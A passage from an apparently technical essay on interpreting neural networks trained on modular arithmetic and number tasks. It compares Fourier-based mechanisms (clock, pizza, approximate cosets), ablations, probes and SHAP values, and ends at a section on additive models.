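   cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

   sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

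3. It gives each candidate answer c the score

   cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged. It then adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

Modulus 5 is small enough to work through by hand. Take 3 + 4, which leaves remainder 2. At frequency 1 each unit is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and the sines are −0.588 and −0.951. Step 2 gives

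cos: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809
sin: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

This is the point at 144°, where the number 2 belongs. Step 3 then compares it with all five candidates, and frequency 2 does the same with steps of 144°:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
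| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to choose the right answer here, but adding the second widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. With modulus 113, the gap at a single frequency can be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

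Step 2 requires multiplication, which a transformer can do in its attention layer because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors. In this network, the weight that a head puts on a is approximately

½ + γ[cos(ω(a + θ)) − cos(ω(b + θ))]

with constants γ and θ for each head. The formula accounts for 98 to 99% of the variance in the weights. In two of the heads, the value vectors consist mainly of waves at the same frequency as the weights, so weight times value gives products such as cos(ωa)cos(ωb). The other two heads appear to amplify the waves. An attention map for a single pair would show only how the weight splits between a and b. The wave appears when we plot the weight over all pairs, and its purpose becomes clear only with the value vectors.

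### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The weights show which waves the network can use to represent its inputs and compute its answers. Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had a substantial size. They also applied it to the matrix that turns the activity of the 512 neurons into scores for the 113 answers. Ten patterns, the sine and cosine in c for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

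The activations show what the network computes for particular inputs. Each of the ten patterns in the output matrix goes with a direction in the space of neuron activity, and step 3 works only if the activity along that direction is a wave in a + b. It nearly is. For the cosine at frequency 14, for example, the two largest terms are

44.6·cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − 43.6·sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

which is close to 44.1·cos(ω(a + b)). Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b accounts for between 93 and 98% of the variance. At the output, the network produces more than 1.4 million scores over all pairs and candidates, and a formula with five fitted coefficients, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of their variance.

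The ablations test whether the network needs anything else. For 433 of the 512 neurons, Nanda and colleagues had found that a formula using waves of one frequency and their products explained over 85% of the variance. They replaced the activity of these neurons with the formula, and also tried several stricter changes:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
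| Keep only waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network without the ten directions does worse than chance. This result is not fully independent evidence, because the weights had already shown that the output matrix barely responds to any other direction. Replacing the neurons is a better test of the middle of the algorithm, because the network could have depended on the part of their activity that the formulas miss, but the test showed that it did not.

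Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This test changes only the output, so any other network with the same scores would give the same result. The test is therefore evidence about the learned function, but not about the steps that compute it.

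Each kind of evidence would be weak alone. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use, so finding a wave in the weights does not prove that it matters. Waves in the activations could be a by-product, like the jet mass that a probe finds in a physics network. An ablation can show that ten directions are necessary without showing what they represent. Together, the findings fit as steps of one calculation. The neurons supply cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)), the output matrix multiplies them by cos(ωc) and sin(ωc), and the network works at least as well without the rest.

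Nanda and colleagues did this analysis after training, but that does not weaken their conclusion. They could measure the activations on all 12,769 inputs, so they did not have to assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones they had checked. The last step of the algorithm is a direct statement in the sense used here, because it can be calculated from the trained weights alone. The account of the middle of the algorithm is less complete, since the formulas fit only 433 of the 512 neurons and describe what the feed-forward layer produces but not how.

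Four more networks with the same design but different random starting points also used this algorithm. Each had three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found the same identities in an image generator. It receives pictures of two letters, where A to W stand for the remainders modulo 23, and draws the letter for their sum.

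Ablation also shows that the network was switching from memorised answers to rotation while its outputs on the training pairs stayed almost the same. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the loss stayed low on the training pairs and high on other pairs, but removing the five key frequencies damaged the answers on the training pairs more and more.

### SHAP on the same task

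Suppose that the trained network answers 7 for 100 + 20, and we want to know how much each number contributed to this answer. Let f be 1 if the network's answer is c and 0 if it is anything else, where c = a + b is the correct answer for the pair we are explaining. If all pairs are equally likely, the two inputs are independent, and observational and interventional SHAP values agree. The value function is

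v(∅) = 1/113, because 113 of the 12,769 pairs have the sum c
v({a}) = 1/113, because for any a exactly one value of b gives c
v({b}) = 1/113, for the same reason
v({a, b}) = 1

The SHAP value of a is then

φ_a = ½(1/113 − 1/113) + ½(1 − 1/113) = ½(1 − 1/113) ≈ 0.496

The value for b is the same. Knowing one number doesn't narrow down the answer, so the number that comes second gets all the credit, and each comes second half the time.

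This derivation uses only the fact that the network adds every pair correctly, so it holds for every network that solves the task, including one that stores all 12,769 answers in a table. The SHAP values are also the same for every pair. Both numbers get 0.496 in 0 + 0, just as they do in 100 + 20. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case, a non-additive model of d independent features in which each feature gets f(x)/d regardless of its own value.

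The usual objections to SHAP do not apply here because the inputs are independent, every combination of them can occur, and the calculation is exact. The values are true averages of causal effects, but they don't reveal the algorithm because the effects are the same for all correct algorithms. Giving interactions their own values helps describe only the function. The 2-Shapley values are 0 for a, 0 for b and 112/113 for the pair, which correctly shows that neither input has an average effect by itself, but this is a property of modular addition, so every correct network shares it.

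### The clock and the pizza

The claim that correct networks can use different algorithms needs an example from trained networks, not just a hypothetical one such as a table of answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for one in transformers trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had constant attention weights, which prevent attention from multiplying anything that depends on a by anything that depends on b. The networks with constant weights still reached 100% accuracy.

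Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm that Nanda's group described the clock, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does. Their alternative, the pizza, starts with the same two points on a circle but takes the point halfway between them:

½(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of the line depends only on a + b. In the example with modulus 5, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 4) all have the answer 2. Their midpoints lie at angles of 72°, 72° and 252°, which are on the same line but not all on the same side of the centre. Doubling each angle gives 144°, the position of the number 2. The name comes from the way these lines divide the disc into slices.

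To double the angle, the network needs only absolute values, which its feed-forward layer can easily compute. One way is to use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting scores are

clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the pairs (1, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 2), it is 1, 0.81 and 0.31 respectively. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the pizza algorithm can barely distinguish the answers. Several frequencies help because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

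Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one of the circles in its embedding, its overall accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong at certain values of a − b. When they did the same to the network with ordinary attention, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. In the constant-attention network with only one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, while the clock formula explained 75%.

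Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two responses should be identical under the pizza algorithm, since averaging treats both embeddings alike, but they generally differ under the clock algorithm. The average similarity was 99.4% with constant attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention. They could move networks from one pattern to the other by changing the mix of the two kinds of attention. Some networks showed neither pattern, and only 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clear circles, though their threshold was strict.

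Both networks give the same answers, so SHAP assigns each input number the same value in either network, which is ½(1 − 1/59), or about 0.492, for modulus 59. If we explain the score for c instead of the answer, the values can differ. With one frequency, each number gets ½ under the clock formula and ½·|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| under the pizza formula. Both values are half of the network's score for that input, which the analyst could read without SHAP.

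Even the full set of scores can suggest the wrong algorithm. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the scores of a network with constant attention. The clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, although this network cannot multiply in its attention layer. The neurons also contain small waves at twice the main frequency, which strengthen the correct answer where the pizza algorithm is weak and so make the scores resemble those of a clock. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the scores that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85.

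They also explain how the feed-forward layer doubles the angle, which both earlier groups had left open. Each neuron sets negative inputs to zero and has its own phase φ, meaning the angle at which it responds most strongly. In the output weights this phase is almost exactly doubled. Adding up the neurons then approximates an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

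where φ runs once round the circle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, as in a school exercise on numerical integration. The actual error of the approximation is 3 to 5%. Yip and colleagues could also derive a limit on the error from the weights, without running the network on every pair. The limit is loose, at 48 to 70%, but it means that part of the explanation has the form of a proof about the trained numbers. In 51 of the 151 networks they trained, at least some neurons did not have matching main frequencies for input and output, so the explanation does not cover every network equally well.

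### Do trained networks really differ?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. They examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons in Zhong and colleagues' published networks, one frequency at a time. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. A pure clock would have put the points on the edge of a circle, so the network thought to use the clock algorithm contained the pizza algorithm.

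Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair (a, b) made each neuron respond most strongly. In networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention, a was close to b in most of these pairs. The measured distance between the two types' distributions of pairs was only 0.03. They conclude that both types use the same algorithm and that the pure clock does not occur naturally.

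That conclusion may be slightly too strong. In the networks with ordinary attention, they also found some neurons that combine separate waves in a and b with a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication before the feed-forward layer. Nanda and colleagues had found such products in two of their attention heads. The two types of network also still differ clearly, on average, in how similarly the score responds to a and b, although individual networks overlap. Most likely, ordinary attention does part of the multiplication and the feed-forward layer does the rest. Clock and pizza would then be the ends of a scale, with trained transformers closer to the pizza than Zhong's group believed.

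In the same experiments, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained a network whose mechanism differs more clearly. It has no attention and receives the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together. Its neurons keep cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb) separate, and the points need four dimensions, each with about a quarter of the variance. They form a torus, the surface of a ring, rather than a disc. This network was between 0.17 and 0.20 away from the two transformers on the measure that put them 0.03 apart from each other. Its neurons also respond about equally strongly to all pairs, whereas the transformers' neurons respond weakly when a and b are opposite. This network also adds modulo 59, so if it answers every pair correctly, SHAP again assigns 0.492 to each number.

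### One description for all of them

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks follow one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. For example, 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 have remainder 2 when divided by 3, and 3, 8 and 13 have remainder 3 when divided by 5. Only 8 is on both lists.

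Because 113 is prime, it has no smaller divisors to use in this way, but a wave can produce an approximate version of such a list. At frequency 14, answers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, which is why an answer wrong by 8 scored 0.998. A neuron with this frequency therefore responds to a group such as c − 16, c − 8, c, c + 8 and c + 16. At frequency 35, the neighbours differ by 42. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different group, and the correct answer is the one all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, after cosets, the exact lists in group theory.

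McCracken and colleagues' account predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This held in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, as long as these had trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact lists, as predicted. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks still answered every pair correctly over a wide range of training settings.

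The unifying theorem is less informative than these experiments. According to the theorem, neurons respond only to approximate cosets or combinations of them, but McCracken and colleagues point out in their proof that any wave satisfies this condition. Once we know that the neurons compute waves, the theorem adds a useful way to describe them but rules out very little. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks in yet another way, as taking a majority vote among waves.

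McCracken and colleagues compare the shared strategy to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. Clock and pizza follow the same strategy, since both represent numbers as waves, narrow down the answer at each frequency and add up the results. They differ in how they get from the waves in a and b to a wave in a + b. Clock multiplies, while pizza averages and then doubles the angle. Whether they have the same mechanism therefore depends on how finely we divide the computation into steps, as it did for the small XOR networks with several valid interpretations.

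How detailed the description needs to be depends on its purpose. The shared strategy is enough to explain why these networks can add pairs they have never seen. Shrinking a network by removing frequencies requires the finer description, because a pizza network with too few frequencies will fail on pairs whose two numbers are opposite each other, while a clock network will not. A network that stores its answers in a table uses a different strategy from both, but an analyst with only the SHAP values could not tell it from either.

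## When a Fourier spectrum is only a correlation

A Fourier spectrum lists how strongly each wave is present in a set of numbers, such as a network's embeddings. Anyone with the trained weights can calculate it exactly, so it directly describes the parameters. But if an embedding contains a wave of frequency 14, it is still an inference that the network computes with that wave, like concluding from a large attention weight that a word mattered. This inference was right for the modular addition networks, but researchers needed activations and ablations to establish that, and the spectrum alone has misled people about other networks.

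### One network, two spectra

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. For multiplication, the networks seemed to use all frequencies about equally, whereas addition needs only a few. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the multiplication spectrum looks dense only because the analysis lists the numbers in the wrong order.

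A better order comes from powers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm, base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| A wave in the logarithm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

To multiply two numbers, we add their logarithms and keep the remainder after division by 6. For 4 × 5, the logarithms are also 4 and 5. They add up to 9, which leaves a remainder of 3, the logarithm of 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

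The last row of the table is cos(2π·log/6). If we list the numbers by logarithm, as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, its values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and form one smooth cycle. In numerical order the values zigzag, and an ordinary Fourier transform needs several waves to reproduce them. If we give the number 0 the value 0 and take the cosine together with the matching sine, the ordinary frequencies 1, 2 and 3 each get exactly a third of the power. A classical result about Gauss sums gives the same even split for every prime. A network that used a single wave in the logarithm would therefore have a flat ordinary spectrum.

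Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda's to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, and computed spectra in both orders. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if one dominates.

| | Numerical order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies more than five times the median | 0 | 4 |
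| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Further networks for ten primes between 59 and 113 had four to seven key frequencies each. For 113, about 80% of random starting points led to the same kind of spectrum.

Both spectra are correct, since each transform can be undone. A flat spectrum is therefore no evidence that a network lacks structure. But reordering can also make structure appear where there is none, because 112 numbers have enough orders to make almost any list of values look like a wave. Nguyen avoided this by using the order given by the logarithms, which multiplication determines apart from the choice of base, instead of searching for an order that worked. There are 48 bases for 113, and switching to another would renumber the frequencies without changing how many stand out.

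The neurons respond in a repeating pattern to the sum of the two logarithms, as a clock algorithm would require, but Nguyen reports no ablations that remove the four frequencies or keep only them. The evidence also doesn't rule out the pizza algorithm, since both algorithms begin by placing numbers on circles. Nguyen acknowledges that other algorithms are possible.

There is still good reason to expect such ablations to succeed. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols and starts with random embeddings. If we relabel each number with its logarithm, the multiplication table modulo 113 (without zero) becomes the addition table modulo 112. Training does not depend on the labels, so Nguyen's network is in effect an addition network with unusual labels. The ablation results for addition should largely carry over, although Nanda's group used the prime modulus 113, and 112 is not prime.

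This argument does not cover multiplication modulo 165, where some numbers have no inverse and no single logarithm works for all of them. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts these numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165 and applies a separate Fourier transform to each group. In the largest group, 8 of 79 frequencies account for 97% of the variance in the embeddings, but a formula based on them explains only 71% of the variance in the network's scores. Using separate transforms also gives an analyst more chances to find a pattern, so interventions matter more. The paper describes its Fourier evidence as "only correlational", which is also a criticism made of SHAP, and says that ablations are planned.

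### Peaks that come from counting

Many language models have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. The Fourier spectrum of these tokens' embeddings usually has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 repeats with the last digit, but a peak at that period does not establish that the model has learned to represent last digits. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same peaks in transformers, language models with other architectures, older word embeddings, and a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The peaks in the count presumably reflect writing habits, such as using 50 more often than 47.

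To find out which models had learned more than this, the researchers trained several of them, with about 300 million parameters each, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to predict, from a number's embedding, its remainder after division by T. The score is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0 at chance level and 1, or 100%, for a perfect probe.

| Source of the embeddings | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
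|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent model | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Counts of number tokens | chance | chance |

All four have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer.

Fu and colleagues explain the gap with a theorem about N numbers sorted into T groups by their remainder after division by T. The total Fourier power of the embeddings at period T and its harmonics, divided by N, equals the variance of the groups' average embeddings. If that power is zero, the averages are all equal, and according to the theorem no linear probe can then beat chance. This is slightly too strong. If three even numbers have the values 0, 0 and 3, and three odd numbers all have the value 1, both groups average 1, yet a cut at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. The claim does hold for logistic regression,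 which the experiments use for their linear probes, because its best fit gives the embedding zero weight when the group averages are equal.

The other half of the theorem matters more here. However much power there is at period T, a linear probe may still do hardly better than chance. The proof uses an embedding that consists of a single number:

e(n) = A·r + B·m, where n = mT + r

For T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest, so 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. If A = 5 and B = 0.03, then e(347) = 36.02. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a probe can separate the endings perfectly. If B = 31, then e(347) = 1,089, and its nearest neighbour is 351, at 1,090. The endings are now mixed all along the line. A linear probe can only divide the line into ten intervals, one for each ending, so its accuracy cannot get much above 11%. But changing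 B moves the averages for all ten endings by the same amount, so the power at period 10 is unchanged.

(Power is not quite the same as a visible peak. With B = 50, e(n) is simply 5n, which has the same power at period 10 but no peak there, because the neighbouring frequencies are about as strong. With B = 31, the power at period 10 is 2.6 times that of its neighbours, so the peak is visible and the probe still fails.)

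The LSTM has a similar problem. Its periodic signal is much smaller than the differences between numbers that share a last digit. A spectrum cannot reveal this because it sums the power over all dimensions of the embedding, regardless of which directions contain the wave and which contain the other differences. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, to the LSTM, its κ for T = 10 rose from chance to 39%.

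They also retrained the transformer under conditions that removed some of the information about numbers:

| Training condition | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The peaks were nearly identical in every condition. In the last one, each number still occurred about as often as before, but it had no connection to the words or numbers around it. This is causal evidence that how often each number occurs is enough to produce the peaks. A readable last digit, however, requires context.

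Probing is a stricter test than looking for peaks, but it can also mislead. A linear probe can miss information that is present. With B = 31, for example, every number still has its own value of e(n), so a more flexible classifier could recover the last digit. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, as in the example of the jet's mass. Finally, a probe for remainders tests only for periods that are whole numbers. In Nanda's network, the wave of frequency 14 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07, so no remainder corresponds to it.

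### What earlier studies had besides spectra

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for inferring from spectra that models had learned modular structure. They name the work of Nanda's group and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024). All four researchers on the 2024 paper also worked on *Convergent Evolution*, so they are partly criticising their own work. They are right that spectra don't justify the conclusion, but both studies had other evidence. Nanda's group had removed the waves and measured how much worse the model performed, and Zhou and colleagues had done something similar in a much larger model.

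Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. Each layer's output raises or lowers the scores of the candidate answers, and these changes form a function of the candidate that can be split into waves. The researchers removed either the slow waves, with periods above about 10, or the fast ones:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
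|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. The slow waves apparently determine the rough size of the answer and the fast ones its last digit.

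The filters would not have had this effect on every model that adds correctly. Suppose a layer gave the right answer a high score and every other candidate zero. The waves in this spike all peak at the right answer, so either half of them would still give it the highest score. GPT-2-XL's accuracy fell because neither half was enough on its own. Filtering also gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, which may explain some of the damage but probably not errors that depend so closely on which waves are missing.

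Other claims in the same paper have weaker support. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54% accuracy, but 100% when the researchers gave it pre-trained number embeddings. The embeddings clearly help, but they contain more than waves, so the waves may not be the reason. For two other open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, Zhou and colleagues rely mainly on spectra of the layers' outputs. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they point out that all the errors were multiples of 10. A program that adds digit by digit and sometimes fails to carry would also make errors that are multiples of 10. The criticism in *Convergent Evolution* applies much more to these claims than to the filtering experiment.

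### Waves that the answer barely depends on

Even a good ablation in one model does not settle the question for another. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied addition and subtraction in Google's Gemma 4 12B and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma has visible periodic structure. From about layer 35 of 48, the researchers could find a plane in which the results of calculations form a circle, ordered by last digit.

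To test whether the model uses such structure, they swapped parts of its internal state between two calculations. Suppose one prompt asks for 17 + 14, which is 31, and another has the answer 52. At layer 43, just before Gemma starts to write its answer, each run has a vector of 3,840 numbers. Call them h_b for the first prompt and h_d for the second, the donor. The intervention replaces h_b with

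h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b)

The columns of R are 22 directions, and the bracketed term is the difference between the two runs along them. The rest of h_b is unchanged. If Gemma now writes 52 instead of 31, these directions contain enough information to change the answer. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted R until swaps worked, then tested the directions on other pairs. The full swap produced the donor's complete answer in 69 to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or an image.

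They then ranked the directions by how closely they aligned with Fourier waves, and swapped only some of them:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the full swap | 16 | 22 |
| Share of the full effect from the 11 most wave-like | 84% | 23% |
| Share from the remaining directions alone | little | 7% |
| Success when steering along the waves directly | 52% | about 5%, near chance |

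In Llama, the waves mostly determine the answer. In Gemma, the circle is visible, but the model mostly does not compute with it. The two shares for Gemma also add up to only 30%, so most of the effect requires both sets of directions at once, an interaction like the one in the function x₁x₂.

The comparison somewhat favours Llama, because 11 directions are two thirds of its total but only half of Gemma's. Llama also writes a two-digit number as a single token, while Gemma writes one digit at a time and has to get both right. These differences could explain part of the gap. But the 11 directions also aligned much less with the waves in Gemma, with an average squared cosine of 2.6%, against 13.1% in Llama. Direct steering stayed near chance at every layer and position Juan and colleagues tried.

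### Keeping the waves and removing them

A successful swap shows that some directions are sufficient to change an answer, but the model may not need them. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages that had different tokens for the same numbers, with 20 networks for each of five task combinations. For each addition or subtraction task, they selected the five frequencies at which waves in a + b or a − b were strongest in the feed-forward layer.

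One test kept only these waves and the layer's average activity, and mean accuracy was between 94.1% and 100%, depending on the task. The other test removed only the waves, which lowered accuracy by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points. If the waves were a by-product that the network didn't use, accuracy would have stayed high in the first test only by luck, and removing the waves would not have lowered it. If the network needed the waves but they worked only in combination with something else, accuracy would have dropped in the first test.

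Removing any part of a network might do damage, so a comparison with random removals is useful. In a related experiment, Riemenschneider and Frank took networks that had learned only addition and removed eight directions that contained the answer. Accuracy collapsed, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. The difference was less clear in networks that had also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, where removing random directions lowered accuracy by 10 to 23 points.

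In the networks that had learned only addition, the two languages used nearly the same eight directions, and removing one language's directions also destroyed the other's accuracy. But when the researchers read an answer in one language through the output weights of the other, they got the right number only 1.1% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The two languages arranged the numbers differently within those directions, so confirming which directions a network uses does not fully establish how it uses them.

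Keeping or removing waves also does not show how a network computes them. Clock and pizza networks both produce waves in a + b, so both would pass the two tests.

A Fourier spectrum is evidence of a mechanism only when it is part of a proposed calculation that makes further predictions. The clock algorithm, for example, predicts which waves the neurons and output weights should contain, how those waves should match, and what removing them should do. A peak at period 10 in a table of embeddings predicts none of this, and a count of tokens has the same peak. Nguyen's multiplication network already has a proposed calculation, but three tests are still missing, which are to keep only the four frequencies in the neurons, to remove only those four, and to check how the two logarithms combine.

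## Models whose parameters can be read directly

An analyst who wants to know which waves a trained transformer uses has to search for them and then show that the network's answers depend on them. The model f(x) = m + A cos x + B sin x, where training sets m, A and B, requires no search, because A is the amplitude of the cosine in the output. The fourth premise of the criticism relies on models like this one, where an analyst can read what the model has learned directly from its trained parameters. How much the premise matters in practice depends on what such models can do.

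### Three tests for a readable number

A reader can interpret a trained parameter by itself only if its effect on the output does not depend on the other parameters. The q in px₁² + qx₁x₂ + rx₂² meets this condition, but the a in (ax₁ + bx₂)(cx₁ + dx₂) does not, because its effect depends on c and d.

To be read directly, a parameter must also have only one possible value for a given function. The bracketed form fails this test too, because different parameter settings can produce the same function. The value of a parameter like a therefore depends partly on which of those settings training happened to reach.

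Finally, the inputs must mean something to the reader. A coefficient of 3 is informative if x₁ is a patient's blood pressure, but not if x₁ is the brightness of one pixel or the 200th entry of an internal vector. Whether a model passes this test depends on the reader and the subject, while the first two tests are purely mathematical.

The coefficients are unique for a function defined on all inputs, including ones that never occur. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the functions x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ give the same outputs on that data but have different coefficients.

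### Additive models

A linear model passes the first two tests. Its coefficient wⱼ is the amount by which the output rises when xⱼ rises by one and the other inputs stay the same. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Each curve can come from decision trees or a small neural network. Nobody could read the weights inside such a network, but a plot shows a curve of one variable completely, so people can read the curves instead.

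The curves are not unique yet, because we can add 5 to f₁ and subtract 5 from f₂ without changing the function. We usually centre them by requiring each fⱼ(xⱼ) to average zero over the data. The constant b is then the average output. To see that this makes the curves unique, suppose two centred versions describe the same function. If we vary xⱼ and hold the other features fixed, both versions must change by the same amount, so their curves for xⱼ differ only by a constant. Both curves average zero, so that difference is zero.

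For example, let f(x) = x₁² + 2x₂, where both features are standard normal. The average of x₁² is 1, so the centred form is

f(x) = 1 + (x₁² − 1) + 2x₂

Centring also removes the loose constant from the match that Bordt and von Luxburg proved between these curves and interventional SHAP values: the values are exactly the centred terms. The reason is short. When feature j is hidden, SHAP averages fⱼ over the population and gets zero, so

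v(S) = b + Σ_{j∈S} fⱼ(xⱼ)

Revealing feature j therefore adds fⱼ(xⱼ) in every order, so the average over orders is also fⱼ(xⱼ). At the input (2, 1), the SHAP values are 3 and 2, which add to the average of 1 to give the output, 6. Correlations between the features don't change these values, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, but they do change observational values. If the features have correlation ρ, the observational value of x₁ is x₁² − 1 + ρx₁ − ½ρ²(x₂² − 1), which depends on x₂ even though the curve for x₁ does not.

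For additive models, SHAP, a post-hoc method, gives the same numbers as the model's own formula. The criticism that SHAP is merely correlational does not apply to these models, at least for the interventional version. The formula also shows that the model has no interactions, which cannot be determined from the SHAP values at one input.

Once a model also includes an arbitrary surface for each pair of features, the terms are no longer unique. The function x₁x₂ can be a single pair term, but it is also equal to

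1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1)

which has a separate term for each feature. Statisticians use extra rules to choose between such versions, and these rules usually refer to the data. If the features are independent and average 0, centring gives the first version. If they average 1, it gives the second. The same function then has no separate effect of x₁ in one population and a clear one in another, so a reader of such a model is also reading something about the population.

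### Models written as Fourier series

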